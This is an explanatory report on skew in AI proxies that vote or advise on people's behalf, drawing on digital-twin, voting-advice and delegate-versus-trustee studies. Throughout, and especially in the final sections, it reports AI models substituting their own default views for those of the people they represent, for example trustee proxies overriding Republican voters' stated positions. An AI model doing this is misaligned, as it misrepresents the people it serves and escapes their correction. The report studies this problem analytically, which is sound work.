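# Bias in AI proxies: whether diverse development teams and testing remove it

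## AI proxies and what counts as skew

An AI proxy is an AI system that votes, advises or decides in place of a particular person, called the represented person. Most current examples run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Like a human agent, a proxy can be wrong about the person it represents. Skew is error that leans the same way across many judgments. Errors in different directions largely cancel when many proxies vote together, but skew does not, so a million proxies can deliver a result that the million people they represent would have voted down. The dispute over bias in AI proxies is about where skew comes from and whether more varied development teams and better testing can remove it.

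### Three uses

The most common use of AI proxies so far is advice on how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggested that the 2026 midterms might be the first American elections in which a meaningful number of voters used AI. It also reported a case from Los Angeles in which Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, recommended the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over a City Council member. The New Republic described a man in Baltimore who spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot, but one hour when Claude summarised the candidates for him. In these cases the voter still marks the ballot and can overrule the advice. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) instead uses more than 50,000 simulated voters to estimate how people who abstained would have chosen in national elections and in votes on local budgets.

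Shareholder voting is a second use. Small investors rarely vote, because one person's stake is usually too small to justify reading the papers. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the fund manager Vanguard let some of its retail investors pick a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible did so. The paper proposes a proxy for each investor, which would collect the investor's preferences through multiple-choice and open questions, then estimate the probability that the investor would support a given proposal. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighting each by the money invested. JPMorgan's asset managers now use a cruder internal system, Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and recommends votes, according to press reports summarised in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, 2026).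 It only marginally fits the definition of an AI proxy, because it advises the bank's portfolio managers rather than representing a particular investor. Similar projects exist for online organisations whose members vote on proposals and on how to spend a shared treasury.

In medicine, the represented person is a patient who cannot speak at all. Doctors and relatives in many countries then follow the standard of substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this is what ought to happen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed answering the factual question with a language model trained on the patient's own data. This would be a digital twin, a model that holds extensive data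 about one real person and answers as that person would. No full version exists yet. Starke and colleagues used simpler methods in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Their models were correct up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the people's own partners.

All these proxies aim to choose what the person would choose. That makes them delegates rather than trustees, who would choose whatever they judged best for the person.

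### The case for political proxies, and its condition

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, set out the political case in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. They argue that citizens elect representatives because they can't all take part in every decision, and that votes express citizens' views only coarsely. A vote for a candidate combines immigration, taxes and health care into one choice. A ballot measure offers only a yes or no to fixed wording, so a popular idea can fail because of a badly drafted phrase, and its supporters may wait years to try again.

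A proxy that had learned a voter's views could convey far more information. It would need to consult the voter only when their past behaviour did not make their position clear. Votes could be held more often, with hundreds of items on a ballot. More speculatively, Schneier and Sanders imagine voters authorising proxies to vote for them, or millions of proxies debating and voting as a kind of legislature. They also hope proxies would distribute influence more fairly, since turnout is often lower among less affluent people and equal access to proxies might narrow the gap.

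They say the scheme fails if proxies misread their voters, get hacked, or are "inherently biased towards someone else's views", such as those of the corporation that built them. They also worry that people who hand over their political decisions may lose the habit of forming opinions, which could happen even with a flawless proxy. To correct misreadings, they suggest that the proxy guess the voter's answer to a new question, show the guess, and learn from the correction how often it needs to ask. This seems a good remedy for scattered mistakes but looks weaker against systematic bias, because a proxy can be consistently wrong without any sign of uncertainty that would prompt it to ask.

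Human proxies have drawn the same complaint. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Daly, a division director at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, accused the few firms that advise on shareholder votes of imposing their own social and political views on American companies. He was open to investment advisers using AI as an aid but did not want it to replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). Replacing the firms with software may only move the problem, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that JPMorgan could replace them as a gatekeeper. The New Republic reported that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in mid-2026 to treat steering by chatbots toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud. This is a weaker demand than Schneier and Sanders's, because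 a proxy would still misrepresent the voter even if the company fully disclosed the proxy's lean.

### Where a proxy's answers come from

A language model acquires its behaviour in two main stages. In pretraining, the developer uses a very large collection of text to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The collection contains many people's positions on rent control, for example, and the model learns which arguments and conclusions tend to go together without anyone writing in a position. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, therefore expect pretrained models to encode the policy preferences of a wide variety of people. They also note that some groups are likely to be missing, such as remote indigenous communities without internet access,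 who contribute little of the text.

Tuning is the later training that shapes how the model answers. Developers may train on example answers, on the judgments of raters (people who compare or score the model's answers), or on written principles. A company usually tunes a chatbot once for all its users, but tuning can also serve a narrower purpose. Gudiño and colleagues used data from 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. They retrained about 12% of the parameters of six existing models on half the participants' choices, along with facts such as their age, education and political orientation. They then tested the models on the other half's choices.

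The instructions a proxy has when it makes a decision also matter. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes giving Claude their views on corporate governance and then a hard case, a shareholder proposal that Microsoft report on human-rights risks in its AI systems. Claude recommended voting no, for the reasons the political scientist would have given. A separate version, with instructions modelled on the principles of a large advisory firm, agreed with that firm on over 90% of 35 real proposals. Small changes in the wording of those instructions noticeably changed the agreement rate, so whoever writes them has some power over the votes.

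### Skew, noise and group skew

Suppose that every choice is a yes or a no, and count yes as 1 and no as 0. For person i,

error(i) = proxy's choice(i) − person's choice(i)

The error is 0 when the proxy is right, +1 when it votes yes for someone who would have voted no, and −1 in the opposite case. Over n people,

skew = mean error = [error(1) + error(2) + … + error(n)] / n

Noise is the spread of the individual errors around that mean. Accuracy, the share of choices a proxy gets right, is a poor measure of skew. Suppose proxies vote for 100 people and get 85 of the votes right. If the 15 mistakes are eight false yeses and seven false noes, the yes total is off by one vote, but if all 15 are false yeses, it is off by 15.

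Group skew is the same average taken over part of the population, and it can be large even when the overall skew is close to zero. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave two language models the profiles of thousands of American survey respondents, covering race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and compared the presidential votes the models predicted with the votes the respondents reported. For 2016, Claude's overall Democratic share was within about 0.1 percentage points of the reported share, but it was 9.4 points too low among men and 8.6 points too high among women. The two errors offset each other in the total, but they made the simulated gap between men and women about three times the real one.

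Qi and colleagues also ran each profile five times. Claude returned the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, and taking the majority of the five did not measurably reduce the largest errors for racial groups. Errors can thus vary from person to person but stay the same for each person, and then running the model again does not help. If Schneier and Sanders's proxy, which asks the voter when it is unsure, measured its certainty by whether repeated runs agreed, it would hardly ever have asked these respondents anything.

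Measuring any of these quantities requires knowing the person's own choice. Surveys record that choice, but in medicine it is often unavailable. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) concede in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that there may be no record, that the patient can't be asked, and that illness may have changed a patient who recovers. They suggest instead giving hypothetical cases to people who can still answer and comparing the predictions with their choices. This test measures skew among the people who take it. Its results apply to patients only to the extent that people would make the same choices in a real emergency.

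### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how a small lean in each answer becomes a large one in the result. It is arithmetic, not a finding about any real system. Measure support for a proposal from 0% to 100%, and let

proxy answer = (1 − w) × person's view + w × default stance + noise

The default stance is the answer the model gives when it has no information about whom it represents. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the proxy's answer that comes from the default stance. The proxy reproduces the person's own answer, apart from noise, when w = 0, and gives the same answer for everyone when w = 1.

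Let average support be 50%, the default stance a firm yes (100%), and w = 0.2. The average proxy answer is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60%. The number of people appears nowhere in that sum. Adding people shrinks the effect of the noise, so the result only settles more firmly on the wrong figure. In general,

skew = w × (default stance − average view)

which here is 0.2 × 50, or 10 points. If the average answer decides the vote, any proposal with real support above 37.5% will pass. The burden is uneven, too. A complete supporter has a perfect proxy, while a complete opponent has one that reports 20% support.

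The default may also depend on what little the model knows about a voter. When Qi and colleagues stated only a voter's gender, Claude assigned the whole group to one candidate in all 20 repetitions. Suppose the default is 100% Democratic for women and 0% for men, real support is 50% in both groups and w = 0.2. The proxies would then report 60% for women and 40% for men. With equal numbers of men and women, the total would be exactly right, but the proxies would show a 20-point gender gap that doesn't exist among real voters. The real errors may have arisen differently, but this explanation is consistent with the finding that removing gender from the 2020 profiles cut Claude's largest gender error by 42%. Removing race, however, raised the average error across racial groups by over 40%, so withholding information doesn't always reduce error.

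Researchers can observe the default stance directly. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) asks a model whether it would support a policy, and separately how the subject of a written biography would vote on it. The weight w is harder to measure, and it probably changes with the question and with what the proxy knows. In *Habermolt* (2026), Low, Duys and colleagues found tentative evidence that w exceeds zero. On their public platform, AI agents write opinions on behalf of absent users. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (0.745 against 0.649 on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1). Low and colleagues suggest that the model's own prior may explain this, but the evidence is only suggestive because just 33 opinions came from interviews.

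### Two remedies

Two proposed remedies are more diverse development teams and testing. If a skew reflects assumptions that the developers share, colleagues with other assumptions might notice it, or choose different data, raters and instructions. A bias audit tests a model by giving it fixed questions or tasks and scoring the answers for political or social lean, which developers can then try to correct.

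Either remedy might remove a skew or only average it out. A skew is removed when each proxy matches its own person, which in the model means that w falls to zero. It is averaged out when proxies that lean in opposite directions are combined without being changed. Suppose half the population has proxies that default to yes and the other half has proxies that default to no, with w still at 0.2 and real support at 50% in both halves. The proxies report 60% support in the first half and 40% in the second, so the total is a correct 50%, but many people still have a proxy that misstates their view.

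The correction works only if the defaults happen to fall on opposite sides and real support happens to lie midway between them. If two builders' systems default to 100% and 90%, the mixture gives 59%. If real support is 80%, opposite defaults of 100% and 0% pull the total down to 74%. An error of that size may be tolerable in an election or a shareholder vote, where only the total counts. But a patient has one decision to make, and other patients' errors can't offset a mistake in it. If a patient would certainly refuse a treatment, a model that defaults to yes gives 20% support and one that defaults to no gives 0%. Their average is 10%, which halves the first model's error but is less accurate than using the second model alone.

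## How closely AI proxies match the people they stand for

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far between AI proxies and the people they represent. The team, based mainly at Columbia University, ran 19 studies in which people and their digital twins answered the same questions. They preregistered the studies, filing their plans and measures before collecting the data. The 164 outcomes ranged from willingness to share a news article to attitudes toward hiring algorithms. The 1,784 participants each took part in seven or eight studies on average.

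The twins drew on Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each spent almost two and a half hours answering over 500 questions. More than half of the questions were about personality. The rest covered reasoning ability, economic preferences, prices and well-known experiments on biases in judgment. Only 14 questions asked about background, such as income, religion and party. To create a twin, the researchers put all of one person's answers into the instructions for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and told it to answer new questions as that person would. They then invited the same people back for new studies. A twin therefore couldn't look up the answers, just as a voting proxy couldn't look up a voter's opinion of a new ballot measure.

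### What the scores mean

Peng and colleagues scored each twin on how far its answer lay from the person's:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The researchers averaged accuracy across participants for each outcome, and then across outcomes. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. The correlation is close to 1 if people with higher answers also had twins with higher answers, and close to 0 if the answers are unrelated.

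To see what the personal data contributed, they repeated the exercise with less of it.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 background questions only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. If random answers count as 0% and perfect ones as 100%, the full twins reach 32%. The same model with no information about the person reaches 28%, so more than 500 personal answers added about four points. The difference between the full twins and those with only background data was not statistically significant.

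Random answers score so well because two numbers picked at random from a scale are, on average, only a third of its length apart. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a proxy that always chose the midpoint would do even better, with an accuracy of 0.75, despite having no information about anyone. Real answers are not spread evenly, so 0.75 isn't a benchmark for these studies. But the example shows that a proxy can get a respectable score by staying close to the middle, and the score alone can't distinguish this from knowledge of the person.

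Giving everybody the same answer does not raise the correlation. (The model with no personal data scored slightly above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question.) The personal data did help by this measure, but a correlation of 0.197 is still low. The twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.197 squared). Peng and colleagues compare the correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

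Correlation also misses errors that push all the answers in the same direction, which matter for voting. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only background data might answer 3 for both, while twins with full data might answer 3 and 5. The full-data twins put the two people in the right order, but each is still off by one point, and the errors are now in the same direction instead of opposite ones. The correlation therefore improves while the skew gets worse. A company that wants to know which customers are most interested in a product may need only the order, but a vote depends on the level of the answers.

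The twins' average answer often differed from the people's average. The gap was 0.352 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers), and it was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. According to Peng and colleagues, this makes the twins' average about as good an estimate as the average from a survey of ten people. Surveying more people would reduce a small survey's error, but adding more twins would not shrink this gap, because it comes from skew in their answers.

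### How much of the error is the model's fault

The twins did relatively well on questions about reasoning and technology, and worse than average on politics and on topics where some answers are more socially acceptable than others. A political proxy would deal mostly with these last two areas.

The researchers found little sign that a better model helped. They tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 they retrained on the Twin-2K-500 data. GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero did best, with a correlation of only 0.232. Newer models may do better, but nothing in this comparison suggests that the twins' problem was a lack of general ability. A summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well as the full set.

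Part of the problem may be that people are hard to predict. For 106 of the outcomes, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' real answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The digital twins, which had seen no answers to the question, matched the correlation that the model reached with about 180 people. Some of the gap between 0.197 and 1 therefore reflects what 500 answers leave out about a person, not a failure of the language model, and this part could be noise. Skew shows up in the direction of the errors, and Peng and colleagues looked for five forms of it.

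### Five distortions

First, the twins differ too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In a study of social mobility, almost every twin answered that its person's father had gone no further than high school. Peng and colleagues explain this as a strong pull from the underlying model. When they tested this explanation, they found that the full twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data (an average gap of 17.5% of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (25.2%).

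These figures also show a weakness in the simple formula from the previous section, which places a proxy's answer on the line between the default stance and the person's view. Without personal data, the model's answers differed from the person's by 26.6% of the scale. If the personal data had moved each answer 17.5 points straight toward the person's, a gap of about 9 points would have remained, but the actual gap was 25.2 points. Some of the movement is random variation between runs, but the personal data seems to have changed the answers a good deal while bringing them only slightly closer to the person's own.

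The second distortion is that the twins' answers moved largely toward the stereotype of the person's group. The full twins differed from twins built from background data alone by 13.2% of the scale, less than they differed from either the default stance or the real people. In a study of hidden fees, conservatives supported regulating prices less than liberals did, and the twins reproduced that pattern but exaggerated the support among liberals. In Qi and colleagues' study, Claude similarly exaggerated the gap between men's and women's votes, tripling it. The profiles in that study contained little beyond background facts, so the model had little else to use. The Columbia twins still relied on background facts even though they had hundreds of personal answers.

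Third, the twins represented some groups worse than others. Peng and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's background, and then varied one characteristic at a time. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The result for moderates may partly reflect how accuracy was scored, since people who choose answers near the middle are easier to match with a cautious guess. The income pattern is harder to dismiss, and it counts against Schneier and Sanders's hope that proxies would give less affluent citizens more influence, because equal access to proxies would not be enough if poorer voters' proxies were less faithful.

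The fourth distortion is ideological, though it doesn't fit neatly on a line from left to right. Compared with their people, the twins:

- were more willing to pay taxes for better health care for everyone, but also more likely to agree that people should take care of themselves;
- more often believed that others are fair and can be trusted;
- favoured more government regulation of fees and surcharges;
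- cared more about an employer's sustainability and work-life balance, and less about its prestige and the career prospects it offered;
- objected less to algorithms in hiring, and felt that targeted advertising invaded their privacy less.

Peng and colleagues call this mixture "pro-human" and "pro-technology". The twins were also gentler toward people who donate to both political parties, sometimes even approving of them, whereas human participants penalised such donors, especially when the motive looked like self-interest. None of these differences is dramatic, but most would matter to someone using proxies at scale. For example, a fund that let twins vote on its investors' behalf might see more support for sustainability proposals than the investors would have given, if the lean in the employment study carries over to shareholder votes.

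The twins were also too well informed and too rational. They showed nearly perfect knowledge on questions about fees, unlike the people they represented. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than an existing one makes people more likely to choose the existing one. And they sometimes matched published findings rather than the participants' own responses. The clearest case was the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The human participants showed this effect when choosing a green energy plan but not when deciding about organ donation. The twins showed no effect for green energy and a strong one for organ donation, the subject of a famous published experiment, probably because the model had learned the published result in pretraining.

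A proxy that answers as a better-informed version of the person acts as a trustee rather than a delegate. Some people would welcome that, but nobody has told them about the change. Human overseers may not notice it either. When Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments, their forecasts covered the real effect on humans in all five cases but the effect on twins in only two.

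### Why earlier twins looked better

Two earlier studies had reported much better results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues built twins from two-hour interviews and reported 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Toubia and colleagues reported 88% for Twin-2K-500 in 2025.

Both figures divide the twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers when they retake the survey. This correction is sensible, because people are inconsistent and a proxy can hardly match them better than they match themselves. However, it makes the numbers look larger: the raw accuracy behind the 88% was 72%, which implies that people's own consistency was about 82%.

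The raw accuracy in the newer study, 74.8%, was therefore slightly higher than in the earlier study that looked like a success. Dividing it by the same 82% consistency figure would give 91%, but the same calculation would give 90% for the model that had no personal data and 77% for random answers. These percentages are only illustrative, because the consistency figure comes from a different set of questions. Still, the twins do not seem to have got worse between the two studies. The difference is that Peng and colleagues compared them with a baseline, which the first test of Twin-2K-500 had lacked.

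The choice of questions probably contributed too. Both earlier studies tested the twins mostly on established surveys and experiments, whose results may have been in the model's pretraining data. The reversed default effects show how this could make a twin look more human than it is. Peng and colleagues also could not check how much the interviews used to build the interview-based twins overlapped with the test questions, because the data are not public.

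Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. If almost everyone supports clean drinking water and almost nobody supports a tax on bicycles, a proxy that gives everybody those two typical answers would get a high correlation for nearly every person, because its answers reflect which policies are popular. Peng and colleagues instead calculated the correlation across people for each policy, and by that measure the same proxy would score zero. Their calculation is the relevant one for a vote on a single measure.

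None of this proves that the interview-based twins were poor proxies. A two-hour interview about someone's life may contain information that 279 personality items do not, and a fair test would ask both kinds of twin the same new questions.

### Predicting Brazilians' policy choices

The Brazilian study, which retrained models on real political choices, tested them on a task closer to a voting proxy's. Its 267 participants had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño and colleagues then asked each model which proposal a person outside the training group had picked. Llama 2 was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

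A voter's ideology alone predicts many of their choices, so Gudiño and colleagues also compared the models with a simple rule that assigns left-wing participants Lula's proposals and conservatives Bolsonaro's. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose a proposal from Lula's programme, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices correctly, compared with 71% for the rule. In the three exceptions, left-wing participants chose a proposal from Bolsonaro's programme, which is the kind of choice a stereotype would miss. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule can't predict. This result is evidence for Schneier and Sanders's claim that a proxy could express views that a vote for a party can't.

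However, accuracy varied between groups. All six models predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives or centrists, and college graduates better than people without a degree. Three models were slightly better with younger participants. Some models were more accurate for men and others for women.

The gaps remained when Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on samples with equal numbers from each group, so they can't be explained by the models having had more left-wing participants' choices to learn from. This suggests that the gaps come from something the models had learned before the retraining, but the left-wing participants may instead have agreed more with one another, which would make their choices easier to predict. Gudiño and colleagues had no measure of how predictable each group was to begin with, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

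The education gap matches the Columbia result, but the ideology gap does not. The Columbia twins were most accurate for moderates, while the Brazilian models did worse with centrists than with people on the left. The answer format may explain the difference. On a seven-point scale, a cautious answer near the middle is a good guess for a moderate. A choice between two policies has no middle option, and a centrist's background gives little hint of which one they would choose.

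Gudiño and colleagues also tested how well the models could estimate the preferences of the whole group from a few of its members. They ranked each proposal by its win rate:

win rate = times the proposal was chosen / times it appeared in a pair

Win rates from a random 5% of participants, or about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for another fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. When the initial sample was a quarter of the participants, the gain shrank to between 7 and 10 percentage points. This makes proxies look more useful for filling gaps in a small survey than for replacing a large one. Like any correlation, the measure also doesn't detect errors of scale. If a model pulled every win rate halfway toward 50%, the explained variation would still be 100%, so the measure could fail to show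 the kind of flattening that Peng and colleagues found.

The gains were larger when the model also received some of a person's earlier choices between proposals. This seems to conflict with the Columbia study, where personal answers added little to background data. The results may differ because relevance matters more than volume. A few dozen choices between policies may predict the next such choice better than hundreds of answers about personality and arithmetic.

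The models were also sensitive to the order of the proposals, a weakness unrelated to politics. Before retraining, and with their randomness set to zero, they always chose whichever proposal came first. Even after retraining, some gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the order was reversed. If a ballot lists its options in a fixed order, a preference for the first option skews the models' votes towards whatever is listed first.

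In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) reprints these results and concludes that language models are not ready for full use as citizens' representatives. The thesis adds no new data on citizens, and the models in the Brazilian experiment are now several generations old, so the conclusion about accuracy may be out of date. The finding that accuracy is uneven has some newer support from a separate chapter, in which Gudiño-Rosero built AI versions of Swiss lawmakers from their records between 2003 and 2023 and had those from each party deliberate on twelve bills. The statements they produced often covered more of the views within the party than its official communications did, but mainly for parties of the left and centre.

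### Asking chatbots whom to vote for

A tester can set the right answer for voting advice in advance by writing a profile of a voter whose views match one party, then checking whether a chatbot names that party. The Dutch data protection authority did this before the national election of 29 October 2025. According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament. It compared their advice with that of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that match a voter's answers to about 30 questions with the parties' positions.

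Either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of Greens and Labour, came first in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one of the four chatbots, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). Fifteen parties held seats at the time, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). With equal numbers of profiles for each party, advice that followed the profiles would have put one of these two first about 13% of the time.

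The liberal parties D66 and VVD came first much less often than the top two. The Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB and two others almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly, according to the Dutch version of the press release in Security Management. The chatbots were therefore close to useless as delegates for supporters of these four parties, even if they served PVV supporters well.

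Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project at the authority, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model identifies which side of the political spectrum a voter is on and then picks the party that seems a safe choice for that side. It may also fail to tell apart parties that agree on most issues. The two favoured parties were forecast to win the most seats, so they presumably appear in a lot of text. According to NL Times' *voting aid* page, the regulator warned in March 2026 that chatbots ignore local parties in municipal elections, which would fit the same explanation. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often, so fame can't fully explain their choices.

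The Columbia twins' answers were too close together, while the chatbots underrepresented the political centre and sent voters to two distant parties. These seemingly opposite patterns could both come from giving the most typical answer. That answer tends to be a moderate number on a numerical scale and the best-known party on the voter's side when there are 15 parties to choose from.

The 56% does not estimate how often chatbots would match real voters to the right party. The test used as many profiles for a small party as for a large one, but a real electorate contains more supporters of large parties, for whom the chatbots' favourites are more often right. The test also treated the party closest to the voter on the issues as the correct answer. Real people also vote on trust, the party leader or the coalition they want, so even a perfect match on issues would sometimes name a party they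 would not choose. Only a minority of people use chatbots for voting advice so far, though the practice is more common among the young. In a survey described by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, against 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

A test for political bias that placed each recommendation on a left-right scale could miss this pattern completely. Suppose six parties sit at −3, −2, −1, +1, +2 and +3, with 100 supporters each, and a chatbot sends everyone on the left to the party at −2 and everyone on the right to the party at +2. On the left, supporters of the party at −3 get advice that is one point too far right, those at −2 get the correct advice, and those at −1 get advice that is one point too far left, so the average error is zero. The errors on the right also average zero, as do the errors overall,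 although the chatbot has sent 400 of the 600 voters to the wrong party and four of the six parties have lost all their support.

Testing each party as a separate yes-or-no question reveals the skew. The chatbot makes 100 errors for a party at −1, all of them false noes, and 200 for the party at −2, all of them false yeses. In the Dutch results, the combined share of the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA was about 43 points too high by this count, while on a left-right scale the excess on one side would offset at least part of the excess on the other. Pairing such a chatbot with one that leans the other way would not help, because the first has no left or right lean to correct, and a Christian Democrat who asked both could easily get the wrong party twice.

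## When the model's own view replaces the person's

The digital twins and the Dutch chatbots had instructions to follow a particular person's views, and their answers still drifted toward a standard view. A developer can also make a proxy a trustee rather than a delegate, by asking it to judge for itself what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them rather than serve them. Burke could draw on his own experience, and the voters could remove him. An AI trustee's idea of what is good for people has to come from its training, so the role gives the default stance more weight (a higher w, in the simple model of a proxy's answer).

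An AI representative can easily slip from following a person's views to supplying its own. In their proposal for shareholder voting, Fulay and colleagues describe AI representatives as delegates, but they also hope that later versions will vote as investors would if they had far more time and knowledge. They connect this to "extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that an AI should act on the wishes people would have if they were better informed and more rational. Those wishes nominally belong to the investor, but the model has to supply them, and nobody can check its answer against a real vote because the investor never did the weeks of study.

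### An experiment with invented voters

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay and three colleagues at MIT measured how much the role matters. They first had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, expanding a list of characteristics for each into a biography. There were 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. One of the Democrats, Carlos Ramirez, is a 29-year-old manager at a Californian technology firm who volunteers at his church and plays in a local soccer league.

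The researchers then chose 15 policy questions. Ten covered contested issues, such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. The other five covered carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in drinking water and vaccination, on which experts largely agree. Each question came in two opposite wordings, so a consistent voter who said yes to one would say no to the other.

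Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) answered every question in three ways.

- For the default vote, the model saw no biography. It said whether it supported the policy, judging by the benefit to society as a whole.
- For the delegate vote, it read a biography and predicted how that person would vote.
- For the trustee vote, it read the biography and scored from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for the person, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then turned the scores into a vote.

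The formula is a weighted sum:

U(yes) = α × short-term score(yes) + (1 − α) × long-term score(yes)

U(no) = α × short-term score(no) + (1 − α) × long-term score(no)

The trustee votes yes if U(yes) is larger than U(no). The weight α runs from 0, where only the long term counts, to 1, where only the short term does.

One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal health care, citing her belief in limited government. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. With a weight of α on the short term and 1 − α on the long term, U(yes) is 70 − 15α and U(no) is 50 + 25α, so the trustee votes yes whenever α is below 0.5. Maria's biography doesn't specify α, so whoever sets it decides her vote.

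The researchers also tried a second version, in which the model scored six five-year periods and the formula gave later periods less weight. The results average the two versions. On the contested questions, this is how often the votes matched the model's own default:

| Model | Delegate | Trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
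| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The models' defaults leaned liberal. All four models favoured universal health care, state pensions and more immigration, for example. Across the models, support for increasing immigration averaged 59% among the delegates and 92% among the trustees. The larger model from each company moved further than the smaller one, so these results give no sign that more capable models keep their own views out of the decision.

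### What moved the votes

Some of the change reflects the wording of the questions rather than politics. GPT-4o mini, as a trustee, tended to favour whatever the question proposed. It voted for raising tariffs 97% of the time and, when the question was reversed, for keeping them low 100% of the time. On the ten contested questions in their original wording, where its default was nearly always yes, its trustee votes matched the default 94% of the time, compared with only 51% in the reversed wording. The researchers suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to produce stable scores. GPT-4o's shift is more convincing because it often appears in both wordings. Its trustees were more likely than its delegates to support increasing immigration, and more likely to reject reducing it (93% against 70%).

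Self-interest may explain another part of the change. Margaret, an invented Republican in poor health, helps support her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o's delegate voted against a government pension for everyone over 65 because Margaret believes in self-reliance. Its trustee scored a yes at 85 and 90 and a no at 50 and 40, which produces a yes at every value of α, so the time horizon can't account for the change. Some of the prompts defined a person's benefit in financial, social, personal and professional terms, which leaves little room for a political principle that costs its holder money. A trustee with no political lean at all might recommend pensions, health care and housing to most people on these grounds. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for immigration, where most voters have no such direct gain.

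Republican profiles moved most. Their delegate votes matched the default on 19% of contested questions, and their trustee votes on nearly 62%. Independents barely moved (78% to 81%), and Democrats moved slightly away from the default (92% to 86%). The gap between the two parties fell from 73 points to 24, so in a legislature of such trustees, Republican members would often vote like Democrats. Agreement with the default rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

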